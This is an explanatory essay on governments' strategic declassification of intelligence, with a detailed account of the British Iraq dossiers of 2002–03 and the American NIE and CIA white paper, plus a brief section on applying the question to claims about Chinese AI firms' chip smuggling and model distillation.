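# Strategic declassification of intelligence: Iraq, Ukraine and claims about rival AI

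## How and why governments publish secret intelligence

Strategic declassification is the authorised release of secret intelligence to influence people outside the government. The audience may be voters, a legislature, allied governments, private companies or the adversary the intelligence is about. Intelligence services usually collect and report in secret, so that their own leaders can act on knowledge that an opponent does not know they have. A government that publishes intelligence gives up some of that advantage to influence what others believe or do.

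Two episodes dominate the subject. In 2002 and 2003 the American and British governments published mistaken intelligence that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, which helped to start a war. In the winter of 2021–22 they published accurate intelligence that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine, hoping to prevent a war, but Russia invaded anyway. Dylan and Maguire (2022), in *Secret Intelligence and Public Diplomacy in the Ukraine War*, suppose that many who doubted the warnings about Ukraine did so because they remembered the ones about Iraq.

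The disclosures about Iraq and Ukraine had a famous precedent. On 25 October 1962 Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, showed the Security Council photographs that U-2 spy planes had taken of Soviet missile sites in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy had announced the discovery on television three days earlier, along with a naval "quarantine" of the island, and Soviet officials were denying it. Stevenson wanted to embarrass his Soviet counterpart in public and to win over allied and neutral governments. Officials and commentators have cited his presentation ever since, and did so regularly in early 2022. Nilsson (2025), in *Intelligence and Strategic Communication*, compares it with the speech that Secretary of State Colin Powell gave to the Council in February 2003 to make the case against Iraq. Both men relied on the authority of the American intelligence agencies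 and presented their material as indisputable fact. Listeners could not tell from the way the material was presented that Stevenson's conclusions were correct and Powell's were wrong.

### Declassification, leaks and plants

People tend to call any disclosure of secret information a leak. Dudding, in *Spinning Secrets*, a 2021 article in the Yale Law Journal, sorts disclosures mainly by whether someone in authority approved them and whether the material stops being secret. In a leak, an insider passes secret material to a journalist without authorisation and expects to stay anonymous. A plant looks the same to a newspaper reader, but the government has approved it. A senior official briefs a trusted reporter, the story names nobody, and the underlying document stays classified, so other reporters cannot check it. In a strategic declassification, the government formally lifts the secrecy and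 releases the material under its own name. A president can then quote the document in a speech and hand out copies.

In practice, leaks and authorized disclosures are hard to tell apart, because governments like to be able to deny planting information. Outsiders may not learn until years later, when a president admits it, that a "leak" had approval.

When governments share intelligence privately with allies, it stays secret, but more people can read it. Officials often downgrade a report for this purpose, lowering its secrecy level, usually after removing detail. A downgraded report may still be secret. *Unveiling Public Safety* (Pfaff and Ripley, 2024), a paper for the US intelligence agencies' own university, explains that American agencies also use tearlines, the portions of a report that they have cleared for disclosure.

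"Selective declassification" can be a plain synonym for strategic declassification, but Dudding uses it more narrowly, for authorised releases that pursue a self-serving political goal and leave an intentionally misleading impression, typically because the government holds back documents that point the other way. Since this definition covers only dishonest releases, the term is awkward for comparing releases that held up with releases that did not. Dudding's warning still applies to all of them, because the government has a near monopoly on the files and chooses which part the public sees.

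### What a government actually releases

Governments publish "intelligence" in three forms. Raw intelligence is a single unassessed item, such as a satellite image or an intercepted call. Finished intelligence is a report in which analysts weigh such items and state a judgement. An intelligence-led statement is a public statement that its author says is based on intelligence, published without the intelligence itself.

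The United States released raw intelligence in 1983, when it played recordings of Soviet pilots after the Soviet air force had shot down a Korean airliner. Britain released finished intelligence in 2013, when it published a Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) assessment of chemical weapons use in Syria. The JIC issues agreed intelligence assessments to ministers. The short daily updates on the Ukraine war that British Defence Intelligence has posted on social media are intelligence-led statements. According to Dylan and Maguire, most American and British releases before the invasion of Ukraine were too.

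Governments prefer to publish a statement because raw intelligence can reveal how it was collected. A recording can show the other side which of its channels is insecure, and a photograph can show how good the camera is. When President Donald Trump published an unusually sharp image of an Iranian site in 2019, there was concern that it exposed the capabilities of American satellites. Pfaff and Ripley therefore recommend publishing the main judgements without the raw reporting, and only those in which the agencies have high confidence. They would keep important caveats about how uncertain a judgement is or how thin its sourcing is.

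Readers can check very little of such a statement themselves, but outside evidence sometimes helps. Commercial satellites and phone videos now show troop movements that once only intelligence agencies could see, and investigators who work from open sources can confirm or refute an official claim. After the attempt to kill the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018, the British government relied on details published by one such group, Bellingcat, and Dylan and Maguire think this gave the revelations more credibility. Such checks are possible only when outsiders can find relevant evidence.

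Governments may publish intelligence in good or bad faith, whatever form it takes. Dylan and Maguire distinguish between intelligence that a government believes is accurate, intelligence it has gathered or spun mainly to influence an audience, and intelligence it has made up. They put Russia's material on Ukraine in the last group and the American and British material in the first two. On their reading, even a campaign whose central warning was accurate included some items that officials had chosen or shaped for effect.

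### Motives and channels

Dylan and Maguire find four motives for publishing secret intelligence. A government seeks "support gains" when it wants to justify its own actions. In 1927 London police raided the Soviet trade mission and found little, so Prime Minister Stanley Baldwin quoted decrypted Soviet telegrams to Parliament to defend breaking off relations with Moscow. A government seeks "action gains" when it wants to change what its partners do. In 1917 Britain showed American officials a decrypted telegram in which the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, offered to back Mexican claims to American territory if Mexico entered the war. The telegram helped bring the United States into the war.

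Publishing for "resilience gains" is meant to help people protect themselves, as when Britain publishes its terrorist threat level. "Incrimination gains" come from exposing an adversary, or occasionally an ally, who is denying something. In 2021 the United States published its agencies' judgement that the Saudi state was responsible for the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. Dylan and Maguire think incrimination is perhaps the most common of the four motives, though they accept that one release can serve several. Prebunking, which means exposing an expected deception before it happens so that fewer people believe it, both incriminates the deceiver and prepares the audience. American officials used the word for their releases about Russia in 2022.

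The same authors describe three channels for disclosing intelligence. A government can speak in its own name, as the United States and Britain have done since 2017 when blaming particular states for cyberattacks. It can also share intelligence privately, sometimes with the adversary. John McLaughlin, a former deputy director of the CIA, occasionally travelled to Moscow with messages based on classified intelligence, so that the Russians would know what Washington knew without anyone publishing it. Or a government can work through intermediaries. During the Cold War the Information Research Department, a propaganda unit in the British Foreign Office, supplied material for others to publish without a visible link to the government. It had access to secret intelligence but generally preferred open sources, which cost it less and could be quoted by editors.

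Governments that publish intelligence usually also share it privately with allies, which makes the effect of publication hard to judge. In 1962 the United States briefed its allies privately on the Soviet missiles in Cuba and also showed pictures of them at the United Nations. Before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, allied governments received much more detailed intelligence in private than the public did. When an ally changes its position after such a campaign, the public release may have had little influence.

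### Publishing as a threat

In all of these cases, the government is trying to persuade somebody. *Coercive Disclosure* (Riemer and Sobelman, 2019) draws on Israeli cases to describe a more forceful use, in which a government publishes intelligence to pressure an adversary into changing its plans. In 2010 the Israeli army published a map of the positions of Hizballah, the Lebanese armed group, in one village in southern Lebanon. A year later Israeli officials gave the Washington Post a map of 950 Hizballah sites, many of which the air force would have bombed if war had broken out that day.

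Publishing intelligence puts pressure on an adversary in two ways. The adversary learns that someone has penetrated its secrets, and has to assume that a strike could follow even if nobody threatens one. A public warning is also harder to ignore than a private one, because it involves the adversary's own population, foreign governments and international bodies. The disclosing government can release its material piece by piece, so that the pressure keeps rising until the adversary gives way.

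In the best-documented case, Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu held up a map of Beirut at the United Nations in September 2018 and pointed out three secret sites where, he said, Hizballah was converting rockets into precision-guided missiles. Hizballah emptied the sites within days and had to find new ones. It then carried on with the programme, and the international pressure that Israel had hoped for was limited. The account of the evacuation comes from a senior Israeli military intelligence official, who had reason to present it as an achievement. Riemer and Sobelman's admission that the programme survived is more convincing, because they are veterans of the same service. They conclude that disclosure is often insufficient by itself and works better alongside credible threats and military force.

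In a later journal article of the same name, Riemer and Sobelman (2023) expect coercive disclosure to fail, or to succeed only in part, when the opponent is determined or when the target can withstand public and international pressure. Both conditions fit a large autocracy rather well. In *The effectiveness of coercive intelligence disclosure*, Riemer and Podeh (2026) study Israel's publicity campaign in the early 1960s against the German scientists working on Egypt's missiles. They argue from that case that a campaign may fall short of its aims, have unintended effects, or harm the government that started it diplomatically.

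Successes are also hard to count. If a disclosure deters an attack, outsiders see that nothing happened but rarely see the adversary's deliberations. Nilsson points out that the known cases therefore over-represent failures. He still thinks disclosure alone is unlikely to stop an adversary committed to acting.

### What publication costs

The oldest objection to publishing intelligence is that it can expose sources and methods, meaning the people, intercepts, sensors and techniques that supplied it. Baldwin's speech of 1927 is the standard example. Moscow promptly switched to one-time pads, a much more secure system, and for about two decades Britain could read far less of the high-grade Soviet diplomatic traffic. Britain's codebreaking agency told new recruits the story as a warning about politicians. Disclosure can also harm human sources. Aimen Dean, a British agent inside al-Qaeda, had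 to give up his work there after someone, allegedly in the office of the American vice president Dick Cheney, briefed a journalist about him. That was a plant rather than a declassification, but declassification can do the same kind of damage.

Leaving out the detail reduces this risk but does not remove it. An adversary can work out from a published judgement which few people or systems could have supplied it, and then arrest the source or feed it false information. Pfaff and Ripley add that foreign services and would-be informants may withhold secrets if they expect them to be published.

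Adversaries also adapt their plans, which can make an accurate warning look like a mistake. Dylan and Maguire call this the self-negating prophecy. In 1961 Britain sent forces to Kuwait because it expected an Iraqi attack, but none came. The deployment may have prevented an attack, or Iraq may never have meant to invade. When a government publishes such a warning, the apparent mistake is public too.

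Exposure can also make a crisis harder to settle. During the Korean War, the Truman administration knew that Soviet pilots were flying in combat but kept quiet because a public accusation would have created pressure to respond. Secrecy left both sides room to back down. Dylan and Maguire ask whether exposing Vladimir Putin's plans made it harder for him to call off the invasion of Ukraine without losing face, but they leave the question open. It is also a fair question to ask about any public accusation against a major power.

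Publishing intelligence also puts a government's credibility at risk. Lost credibility is hard to regain because people judge a new claim partly by the last one, however good the new evidence is. Nilsson thinks the Iraq episode damaged the standing of the American agencies for decades. In early 2022, Russian officials exploited that damage by reminding audiences of the "so-called" intelligence of 2003.

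### Probability wording

Intelligence tends to lose nuance when governments publish it. Assessments are expressed in probabilities, which a politician trying to win a parliament's support would rather avoid. Caveats and dissents (one agency's recorded disagreements with a joint assessment) are especially easy to lose between the secret report and the speech.

British analysts try to protect the first of these with the "probability yardstick", a fixed vocabulary that ties each phrase to a range of percentages.

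| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | up to about 5% |
| Highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| Unlikely | about 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | about 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | about 55–75% |
| Highly likely | about 80–90% |
| Almost certain | about 95% or more |

The ranges have deliberate gaps between them so that an analyst has to choose one range instead of settling on a boundary. American agencies use a similar scale with different cut-offs, on which "unlikely" runs from 20% to 45%, so the same word can mean something different in American and British assessments.

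On the yardstick, one or two of every ten judgements that analysts call "highly likely" should turn out wrong even if the analysts have done everything right. A single outcome is therefore not enough to show whether a published judgement was sound. The yardstick covers only how probable an event is. Analysts grade their confidence in the evidence separately, and politicians can easily leave that grade out of a summary. Such formal wording was once rare in public. Dylan and Maguire found that it had become common in the five years before 2022, though British releases did not always include it.

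### Who may declassify

In the United States, President Barack Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the rules for classifying and declassifying information. It defines three levels of secrecy by the harm that unauthorised disclosure could do to national security: "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. The official who classified a document may declassify or downgrade it, and so may that official's successor or supervisor and anyone to whom an agency has delegated the power in writing. The director of national intelligence, who oversees the American intelligence agencies, may also declassify information.

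The president is not bound by this system and can declassify at will. The order forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. According to Dudding, no comparable rule limits the reasons for releasing it. Officials may also release material that still qualifies as secret if the public interest outweighs the harm, but they seldom do. An official advisory board found in 2007 that when they did, it was more often because an agency wanted to publicize its own position.

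Events in 2026 showed how wide the president's power to declassify is. *Trump says he directed Pulte to 'declassify whatever you want'* (Lim, 2026) reported on 1 July that Trump said he had given this instruction to Bill Pulte, then the acting director of national intelligence. In *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants* (DiMolfetta, 2026), a former official warned that a director who did not mind exposing cyber tools, harming foreign relationships or getting people killed "could declassify a lot". Later that month, Trump used newly declassified records about Chinese intelligence to support wider claims about the 2020 presidential election. The records added detail about Chinese collection of information on American voters and about arguments among analysts, but *Trump stretches declassified China intelligence into broader 2020 election claims* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that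 they did not undercut the established findings on the election.

Britain has no such order. As a rule, only the department or agency that produced a document may change its classification. The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime for officials to disclose intelligence without lawful authority, which they have when disclosing it is part of their official duty. In practice, the prime minister and senior ministers decide whether to publish a JIC assessment, and they have to weigh the agencies' worries about their sources against the political case for release.

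### Why the question now arises for AI

The United States treats advanced AI as a matter of national security and uses export controls, which are legal limits on selling goods abroad, to keep the most capable AI chips out of China. Chip diversion means moving controlled chips to a forbidden user, by smuggling or through a front buyer in a third country. Distillation means training an AI model to reproduce a more capable model's answers to a large number of questions. Developers routinely distill their own models, but doing this to a competitor's model without its agreement is contentious. In 2025 and 2026 American officials accused Chinese AI firms of using smuggled chips and of distilling American models. Such claims are much harder for outsiders to check than claims about tanks on a border, because a satellite photograph of a data centre does not show who bought the chips inside or where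 a model's training data came from.

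## The British dossiers on Iraq, 2002 and 2003

On 24 September 2002, with Parliament recalled from its summer break, British Prime Minister Tony Blair published a 50-page government paper, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction*. He used "the dossier", as it soon became known, to argue that Iraq's leader, Saddam Hussein, was still producing chemical and biological weapons and trying to develop nuclear ones, and that the international community had to act. Six months later British troops joined the American invasion of Iraq, but searchers found no stockpiles of such weapons there.

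In Dylan and Maguire's terms, the government wanted support gains, and it published before acting. It also relied on the reputation of the JIC, which had never before produced a public document. Five official inquiries have since examined what the government published. One of them, the *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), was written by a Committee of Privy Counsellors under Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service. It printed long extracts from the secret assessments beside the dossier, so outsiders can see how the wording changed.

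### How the dossier was made

Officials began in early 2002 with a paper on weapons programmes in Iraq, Iran, Libya and North Korea. The Iraq Inquiry (2016), led by Sir John Chilcot, found that these officials considered Iraq a less serious threat than the other three countries. The government nevertheless narrowed the paper to Iraq in the spring, then put off publication until its policy was clearer. Over the summer the press speculated that war was coming. On 3 September Blair asked for the dossier, and the drafters had three weeks to finish it because Parliament was being recalled.

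Blair told Butler's committee that by then there was a "tremendous clamour" for the evidence. According to the Iraq Inquiry, the government had itself fuelled that demand by insisting with such urgency and certainty that Iraq was a threat.

Sir David Omand, the government's security and intelligence co-ordinator, and John Scarlett, the JIC's chairman, decided that the JIC should be responsible for the text. They wanted the dossier to reflect what the agencies actually thought and to give away no secrets. The Assessments Staff, the JIC's small drafting team in the Cabinet Office, assembled it, and the JIC endorsed it. This also suited Downing Street. Alastair Campbell, Blair's director of communications, wrote to Scarlett on 9 September that the dossier's credibility depended "fundamentally" on its being, and being seen to be, the work of Scarlett's team.

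The people involved disagreed about the dossier's purpose. Scarlett said it was in no sense "designed to make a case for anything". Jack Straw, the foreign secretary, said it was meant to make a case for the world to take Iraq seriously. Geoff Hoon, the defence secretary, told Butler's committee that the government would have had to publish such material if it was going to make a case for war. The committee concluded that working on a document the government wanted for advocacy had strained the JIC's usual neutrality.

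Evidence to a separate inquiry under Lord Hutton, a senior judge, showed how closely Downing Street staff followed the drafting. On 17 September Campbell sent Scarlett comments, one of which pointed out that the main text said the Iraqi military "may" be able to deploy chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes, which was weaker than the summary. Scarlett replied that his team had tightened the wording. Two days later Jonathan Powell, Blair's chief of staff, objected to a sentence saying that Saddam would use such weapons if he believed his regime was under threat. Powell thought it helped people who argued that the West would create the danger by attacking. The drafters removed the condition. Scarlett told Hutton that he had rechecked the intelligence and found it supported the change.

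The JIC had assessed on 9 September that Iraq was "unlikely" to use these weapons before an attack. The dossier said only that Saddam did not see them solely as weapons of last resort. Butler's committee excused the omission on the grounds that the JIC had been considering attack scenarios, while the dossier covered the overall picture. That judgement seems too lenient given Powell's email.

### Chemical and biological stocks

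The table compares the secret assessments with the published text.

| Subject | JIC assessments | Dossier |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the intelligence | "sporadic and patchy" (March 2002); "remains limited" (September 2002) | "provides a fuller picture of Iraqi plans and capabilities" |
| Chemical and biological production | "possible" (May 2001); recent intelligence "indicates" it (September 2002) | Iraq has "continued to produce" agents; Blair's foreword: "beyond doubt" |
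| Readiness | Munitions "could be" with units and ready to fire within 20–45 minutes | Some weapons "are deployable within 45 minutes" of an order |
| Uranium | "unconfirmed intelligence" of Iraqi interest (December 2000) | Iraq "sought significant quantities of uranium from Africa" |
| Nuclear weapons programme | Judged to exist, on "very little intelligence" (March 2002) | Iraq "continues to work on developing nuclear weapons" |

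Some of the added certainty came from the JIC itself, before anyone edited a public text. According to *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*, a section of Chilcot's report, the JIC called the picture on biological weapons "unclear" in May 2001. On 9 September 2002 it wrote that Iraq "has a chemical and biological weapons capability" and currently had some agents and weapons available. The JIC wrote the September assessment for military planners, who had to prepare troops for the worst, and warned them that much of it was judgement.

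Butler's committee traced the firmer tone to four reports that MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, received from three sources that August and September, and was struck by how thin they were. In the first, several senior Iraqis passed information through an intermediary, but most of them assumed that Iraq had chemical weapons without direct knowledge. A second source supplied two largely duplicate reports, in which he said it was "common knowledge" in his circle that production was under way.

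The fourth report concerned vehicles fitted with fermentation equipment. The JIC took it to confirm an Iraqi refugee's account of mobile factories for biological agents, although the new informant had not connected the vehicles with biological warfare. The JIC left out a passage in one of the reports suggesting that most Iraqi leaders doubted they could use chemical and biological weapons.

The dossier repeated these worst-case judgements in shorter form and left out most of the warnings. Iraq's production of the nerve agents sarin and VX depended heavily on hidden stocks of raw material, and the JIC did not know how large those stocks were. The dossier did not explicitly mention this gap or the lack of intelligence on where Iraq was making anything.

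The dossier opened with a chapter on the role of intelligence, in which the British Government admitted that intelligence rarely gives a complete account. But the chapter also said that the need to protect sources limited the detail the government could publish. Butler's committee thought that readers might take this to mean that the government had fuller and firmer evidence than it had published. Unlike the public, ministers had seen the JIC's warnings and could allow for them.

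Another report mattered a great deal, though hardly anyone saw it. On 11 September MI6 circulated a claim from "a new source on trial" that Iraq had sped up production of chemical and biological agents and was building more facilities. The report came too late for the JIC's assessment, but it reassured the people drafting the dossier. The head of MI6 briefed Blair on the source the next day, stressing that he had potential but was unproven.

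To protect its source, MI6 kept the report from the specialists in the Defence Intelligence Staff who could have judged whether it was plausible. One of them, Brian Jones, who ran the branch covering nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, put his objections in writing on 19 September. He wrote that his staff had seen nothing that "shows" continued production of chemical agent, although they thought it had probably happened. His managers told him that a report he could not see settled the matter. MI6 withdrew the report in July 2003, after the man who had supposedly supplied the information denied having done so. Butler's committee concluded that Jones had been right to object.

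Blair's signed foreword went further than the main text. He wrote that he believed the intelligence had "established beyond doubt" that Saddam had continued to produce chemical and biological weapons. The JIC had not expressed such certainty in any assessment. In the Commons the same day, Blair called the intelligence picture "extensive, detailed and authoritative". An early draft of the foreword had acknowledged that Saddam could not launch a nuclear attack on London, but the published version omitted this.

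Downing Street had shown Scarlett the foreword. In *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*, Chilcot's inquiry takes this as a sign that Blair's office expected the JIC to raise any concerns. It blames the JIC for not making clear that the intelligence had not established the foreword's claims beyond doubt. Each side could therefore think the other had checked the claims, because Blair had the JIC's clearance and the JIC could regard the foreword as the prime minister's own statement of belief.

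### The 45-minute claim

The most famous sentence in the dossier was based on a single MI6 report from the end of August 2002. An informant had said that Iraqi forces could move chemical and biological munitions into place for an attack in 20 minutes on average and 45 at most. The report did not identify the munitions or the places they would be moved from and to.

In their evidence to Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, members of the Assessments Staff admitted that they did not know either. They had judged that the informant meant battlefield munitions, such as shells, and the time needed to move them from forward stores to nearby units. But they did not include this interpretation in the secret assessment of 9 September or in the dossier. The wording also grew stronger. The JIC had written that munitions "could be" ready within 20 to 45 minutes. The dossier dropped the 20-minute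 figure and the conditional, and changed "munitions" to "weapons". Blair's foreword referred to "some of the WMD".

That last change mattered because, as the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Iraqi Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2003) points out, people use "WMD" both for weapons that could kill thousands of civilians in a city and for artillery shells filled with mustard gas. A time of 45 minutes was unremarkable for shells but would have been startling for long-range missiles. Butler's committee noted that a well-organised unit might hope to fire shells sooner than that. If the 45-minute report had any significance, it was in suggesting that Iraq kept such shells near the front and had arrangements for ordering their use.

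The 45-minute claim appeared four times in the dossier, which also contained a judgement that Iraq had kept up to 20 missiles with a range of 650 km and a warning that it was developing missiles able to reach the British bases in Cyprus. Journalists connected the 45-minute claim to the missiles. On the morning of publication, a speaker on the BBC's *Today* programme called the document cautious on the whole, but said the 45-minute claim was one of a couple of lines "designed to make headlines for the tabloids". That afternoon's *Evening Standard* had "45 minutes from attack" on its front page, and the next day's *Sun* ran a story about Cyprus under the headline "Brits 45 mins from doom".

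Butler's committee wrote to about 60 editors to ask whether officials had steered them to the claim. None of those who replied reported any steering before publication, though some journalists were pointed to passages in the foreword afterwards. Nobody in government corrected the headlines. Hoon told the Hutton Inquiry that he had known the claim referred to battlefield munitions. Blair said he learned this only after the war.

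The committee thought the JIC should not have used the report without stating what it believed the report referred to. One witness suggested that the drafters could have written that a source had claimed some weapons might be deployable within 45 minutes, but that the type of weapon and the circumstances were unclear. That would have been accurate and probably made no headlines. By July 2004 MI6 doubted one of the people who had passed the information on, and in October Straw told Parliament that MI6 had withdrawn the report.

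### Uranium from Africa

The claim about uranium fared better under review. All sides accept that Iraqi officials visited Niger in early 1999. Niger earned almost three-quarters of its export income from uranium ore and had sold some to Iraq before, so British analysts suspected that the visitors wanted to buy more. In December 2000 the JIC reported only "unconfirmed intelligence" of Iraqi interest. During 2002, further sources told Britain that the officials had gone to negotiate a purchase, and separate intelligence suggested that Iraq had also made inquiries in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The sources disagreed about whether Niger had agreed to sell.

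While the British were preparing the dossier, the CIA advised them against suggesting that Iraq had obtained any uranium, but agreed that there was evidence it had tried. The drafters kept to the word "sought", and Blair told the Commons that he did not know whether Saddam had succeeded. Butler's committee therefore called the claim "well-founded", a verdict on whether the government had grounds for what it published, not on whether Iraq was really trying to buy uranium.

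In March 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, announced that documents describing a sale of uranium by Niger to Iraq were forgeries. The British government had not seen the documents when it wrote the dossier and had relied on other reports, but many people concluded that the forgeries discredited its claim.

The inspectors' findings about the visit are a better reason for doubt. Iraq told them that Wissam al-Zahawie, its ambassador to the Vatican, had gone to Niger to invite the country's president to Baghdad. The excerpts from his travel report that Iraq gave them did not mention buying uranium, and he gave the same account when they interviewed him. The IAEA added that it could not prove Iraq had never sought uranium. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, later reported finding no evidence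 that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991. Britain has never published its own intelligence on the visit, so outsiders cannot settle the question.

The wider nuclear passages lost caveats in the same way as the chemical ones. The British Government left out the JIC's admission that it had "very little intelligence" on a nuclear weapons programme. Iraq had also tried to buy aluminium tubes that might serve in centrifuges for enriching uranium. The government stated that it had no definitive intelligence linking the tubes to a nuclear programme, but omitted that they would need substantial re-engineering before they could be used in centrifuges. It made clear that Iraq could not build a bomb without key equipment and materials from abroad.

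### The February 2003 dossier

In early February 2003 Downing Street gave journalists travelling with Blair a second paper, *Iraq – Its Infrastructure of Concealment, Deception and Intimidation*. A government communications unit that reported to Campbell had compiled it to show how Iraq hid its weapons from UN inspectors. On 3 February Blair told the Commons that the government had issued "further intelligence".

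Glen Rangwala, a politics lecturer at Cambridge, recognised that the paper had copied long passages, without credit, from an article that Ibrahim al-Marashi, a researcher in California, had published five months earlier in the *Middle East Review of International Affairs*. The paper even reproduced one of his misplaced commas. Al-Marashi had drawn on Iraqi documents captured in 1991, so part of what the government presented as a current picture of Saddam's security services was 12 years old. The paper also made his wording stronger. It changed "monitoring" foreign embassies to "spying on" them, and described the "opposition groups" that Iraqi intelligence aided abroad as "terrorist organisations". Channel 4 News broadcast the discovery on 6 February, a day after Colin Powell had praised the paper at the United Nations. Downing Street soon admitted that it should have credited al-Marashi.

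The paper included some real material from the agencies. But the Intelligence and Security Committee found that the compilers had not separated this material from the rest or checked it with the agency that supplied it, and that the JIC had not cleared it. Readers who had been told that the paper was intelligence could not tell which parts came from secret sources and which from a journal. The affair also damaged the first dossier, which many people had found dull when it was published. Analysts quoted by RFE/RL (2002) saw little new in it. Butler's committee attributed some of the later attention to the dossier to the row over the February paper.

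### Good faith and unjustified certainty

In May 2003 a BBC reporter alleged that the government had ordered the dossier "sexed up" and had published the 45-minute claim probably knowing that it was wrong. His source was David Kelly, a government weapons expert, who was found dead in July after his name became public. Hutton, whom the government appointed to investigate the death, reported in January 2004 that the allegations were unfounded, because the intelligence had come from a source MI6 considered reliable and the JIC had approved the text. But he thought Blair's wish for a strong dossier might have subconsciously influenced Scarlett and his colleagues.

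The Iraq Inquiry records that Hutton ruled two questions outside his terms of reference: whether the intelligence was reliable, and whether it was strong enough to justify war. Many people still read his report as clearing the government altogether.

Butler's committee reviewed the reliability of the intelligence six months later. It found "no evidence of deliberate distortion or of culpable negligence" in the JIC's assessments, and no sign that officials had bent them to suit policy. But it also found that MI6 had not checked some of its sources well enough, and that the JIC's assessments of chemical and biological weapons had tended to be over-cautious and in places assumed the worst. The committee concluded that the dossier's judgements went to "the outer limits of the intelligence available" but not beyond them. It criticised the government's public presentation of the material, calling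 the omission of the JIC's warnings a "serious weakness" and saying that publication in the JIC's name had put more weight on the intelligence than it could bear. Blair accepted the conclusions in full the day they were published, according to Hansard (2004), the parliamentary record.

The phrase about outer limits is more lenient than it sounds. Most sentences in the dossier, checked one at a time, had support in some JIC paper. But a document in which every judgement goes as far as the evidence allows gives readers a much stronger impression than the evidence does. "Beyond doubt" is hard to fit within any limit. Butler was blunter in a House of Lords debate in 2007, when he called Blair "disingenuous" for not telling the public how little the intelligence agencies knew.

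Chilcot, who had sat on Butler's committee, led the Iraq Inquiry, which took much longer than Butler's and reported in 2016. It concluded that Blair's statement and the dossier had presented the judgements about Iraq's capabilities "with a certainty that was not justified", and that this was clear from the JIC's papers at the time. It also found that from late 2001 the government's public statements had conveyed more certainty than the JIC's assessments did. The Inquiry found that the government had designed the dossier to win support for urgent action to disarm Iraq, whereas Butler had decided that it was not meant to make the case for any particular course of action. Like Hutton, the Inquiry found no evidence that Downing Street had improperly influenced the text.

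The best defence of those involved is that they believed what they published. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and deceived inspectors for years. After the 1991 war, inspectors discovered that it had been closer to a nuclear weapon than Western agencies had thought. Many other governments shared the British view. Hans Blix, who led the UN inspections in 2002 and 2003 and became a prominent critic of the war, wrote that his "gut feelings" had been that Iraq still kept banned items. Even Jones, the dissenter, thought production had probably continued.

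That rules out simple lying about the weapons. It does not excuse the missing caveats, though strong belief may help to explain the omission, since a warning about thin evidence looks like a formality to someone who is already convinced. Officials remained confident during the inspections of early 2003. When inspectors visited site after site and found little, officials assumed that Iraq was hiding things well. Butler's committee was surprised that nobody formally re-evaluated the intelligence at that point.

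Ron Manley, a former weapons inspector in Iraq, argued in openDemocracy that a public document without the normal caveats would have caused trouble even if troops had found weapons, because people would still have questioned its other unqualified claims. Butler recommended a clearer line between assessment and advocacy. ASPI's *Presenting intelligence* notes that when Britain published the JIC's view on Syria in 2013, it released the complete assessment.

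## The American public case against Iraq, October 2002 to February 2003

On 4 October 2002, ten days after the British dossier came out, the CIA published a white paper called *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002). Congress was a week away from voting on whether President George W. Bush could use force against Iraq. The CIA took the white paper's main conclusions from a secret National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the American agencies' most authoritative kind of joint assessment, which they had finished on 1 October. Members of Congress could read the NIE, but voters had only the white paper. The government released much of the NIE's summary in 2003, so outsiders can now compare the two.

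### A three-week estimate

Four Democratic senators on the intelligence committee, not the White House, requested the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) in September 2002. Richard Durbin wrote first, and he also wanted an unclassified summary for the public. The agencies had covered Iraq's weapons in many other papers but had never devoted an NIE to them. When Senator Richard Lugar remarked at a hearing that Bush did not have the benefit of an NIE, George Tenet, the CIA director, replied that he briefed the president six mornings a week.

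A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) typically takes three to six months. The drafters of this one began around 12 September and copied much of the text from existing papers. Analysts from the different agencies reviewed the draft in a one-day meeting, and the agency heads approved it on 1 October. Nobody sent it to outside experts. One senior official said they would have been no more than "an amen chorus".

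Many of the analysts later regretted that the estimate was written so quickly. *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's report on prewar intelligence, quotes a State Department analyst who thought the summary did not properly reflect the more careful text behind it. This worried him because many people read only the summary. A CIA analyst would have preferred the wording "we assess that Baghdad has" chemical and biological weapons to the flat statement that it had them. But most of the analysts told the committee that more time would not have changed their basic conclusions, and the committee agreed.

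In the summary, the CIA's *Key Judgments* (2002), the agencies judged with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and with moderate confidence that it would probably have a nuclear weapon by 2007 to 2009. They thought it had stockpiled 100 to 500 tonnes of chemical agents and was developing a drone that was probably meant to spread biological agents. They had low confidence in their ability to say when Saddam Hussein would use such weapons.

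Three agencies recorded dissents. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) did not think the evidence showed that Iraq had restarted a full nuclear weapons programme. The Energy Department, which runs the American nuclear laboratories, thought Iraq had restarted one but rejected the main evidence, a purchase of aluminium tubes. Air Force intelligence thought the drone was too small to be mainly a weapon and was more likely meant for reconnaissance. An INR analyst agreed, but said he did not add his bureau's name to the Air Force's dissenting footnote because the process moved so fast.

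### What the white paper left out

The CIA had started work on the white paper in May 2002, four months before any senator asked for an NIE, because a committee of senior White House and departmental officials wanted a white paper. The draft lacked a strong summary, so in September the officials in charge decided to declassify the NIE's summary and use that. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) sets the classified and public versions of the summary side by side.

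| Subject | Secret NIE | White paper |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical production | "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" | "Baghdad has begun renewed production" |
| Chemical stocks | "little specific information", but "probably" 100 to 500 tonnes | "probably has stocked a few hundred metric tons" |
| Biological programme | "We judge that all key aspects" are active | "All key aspects" are active |
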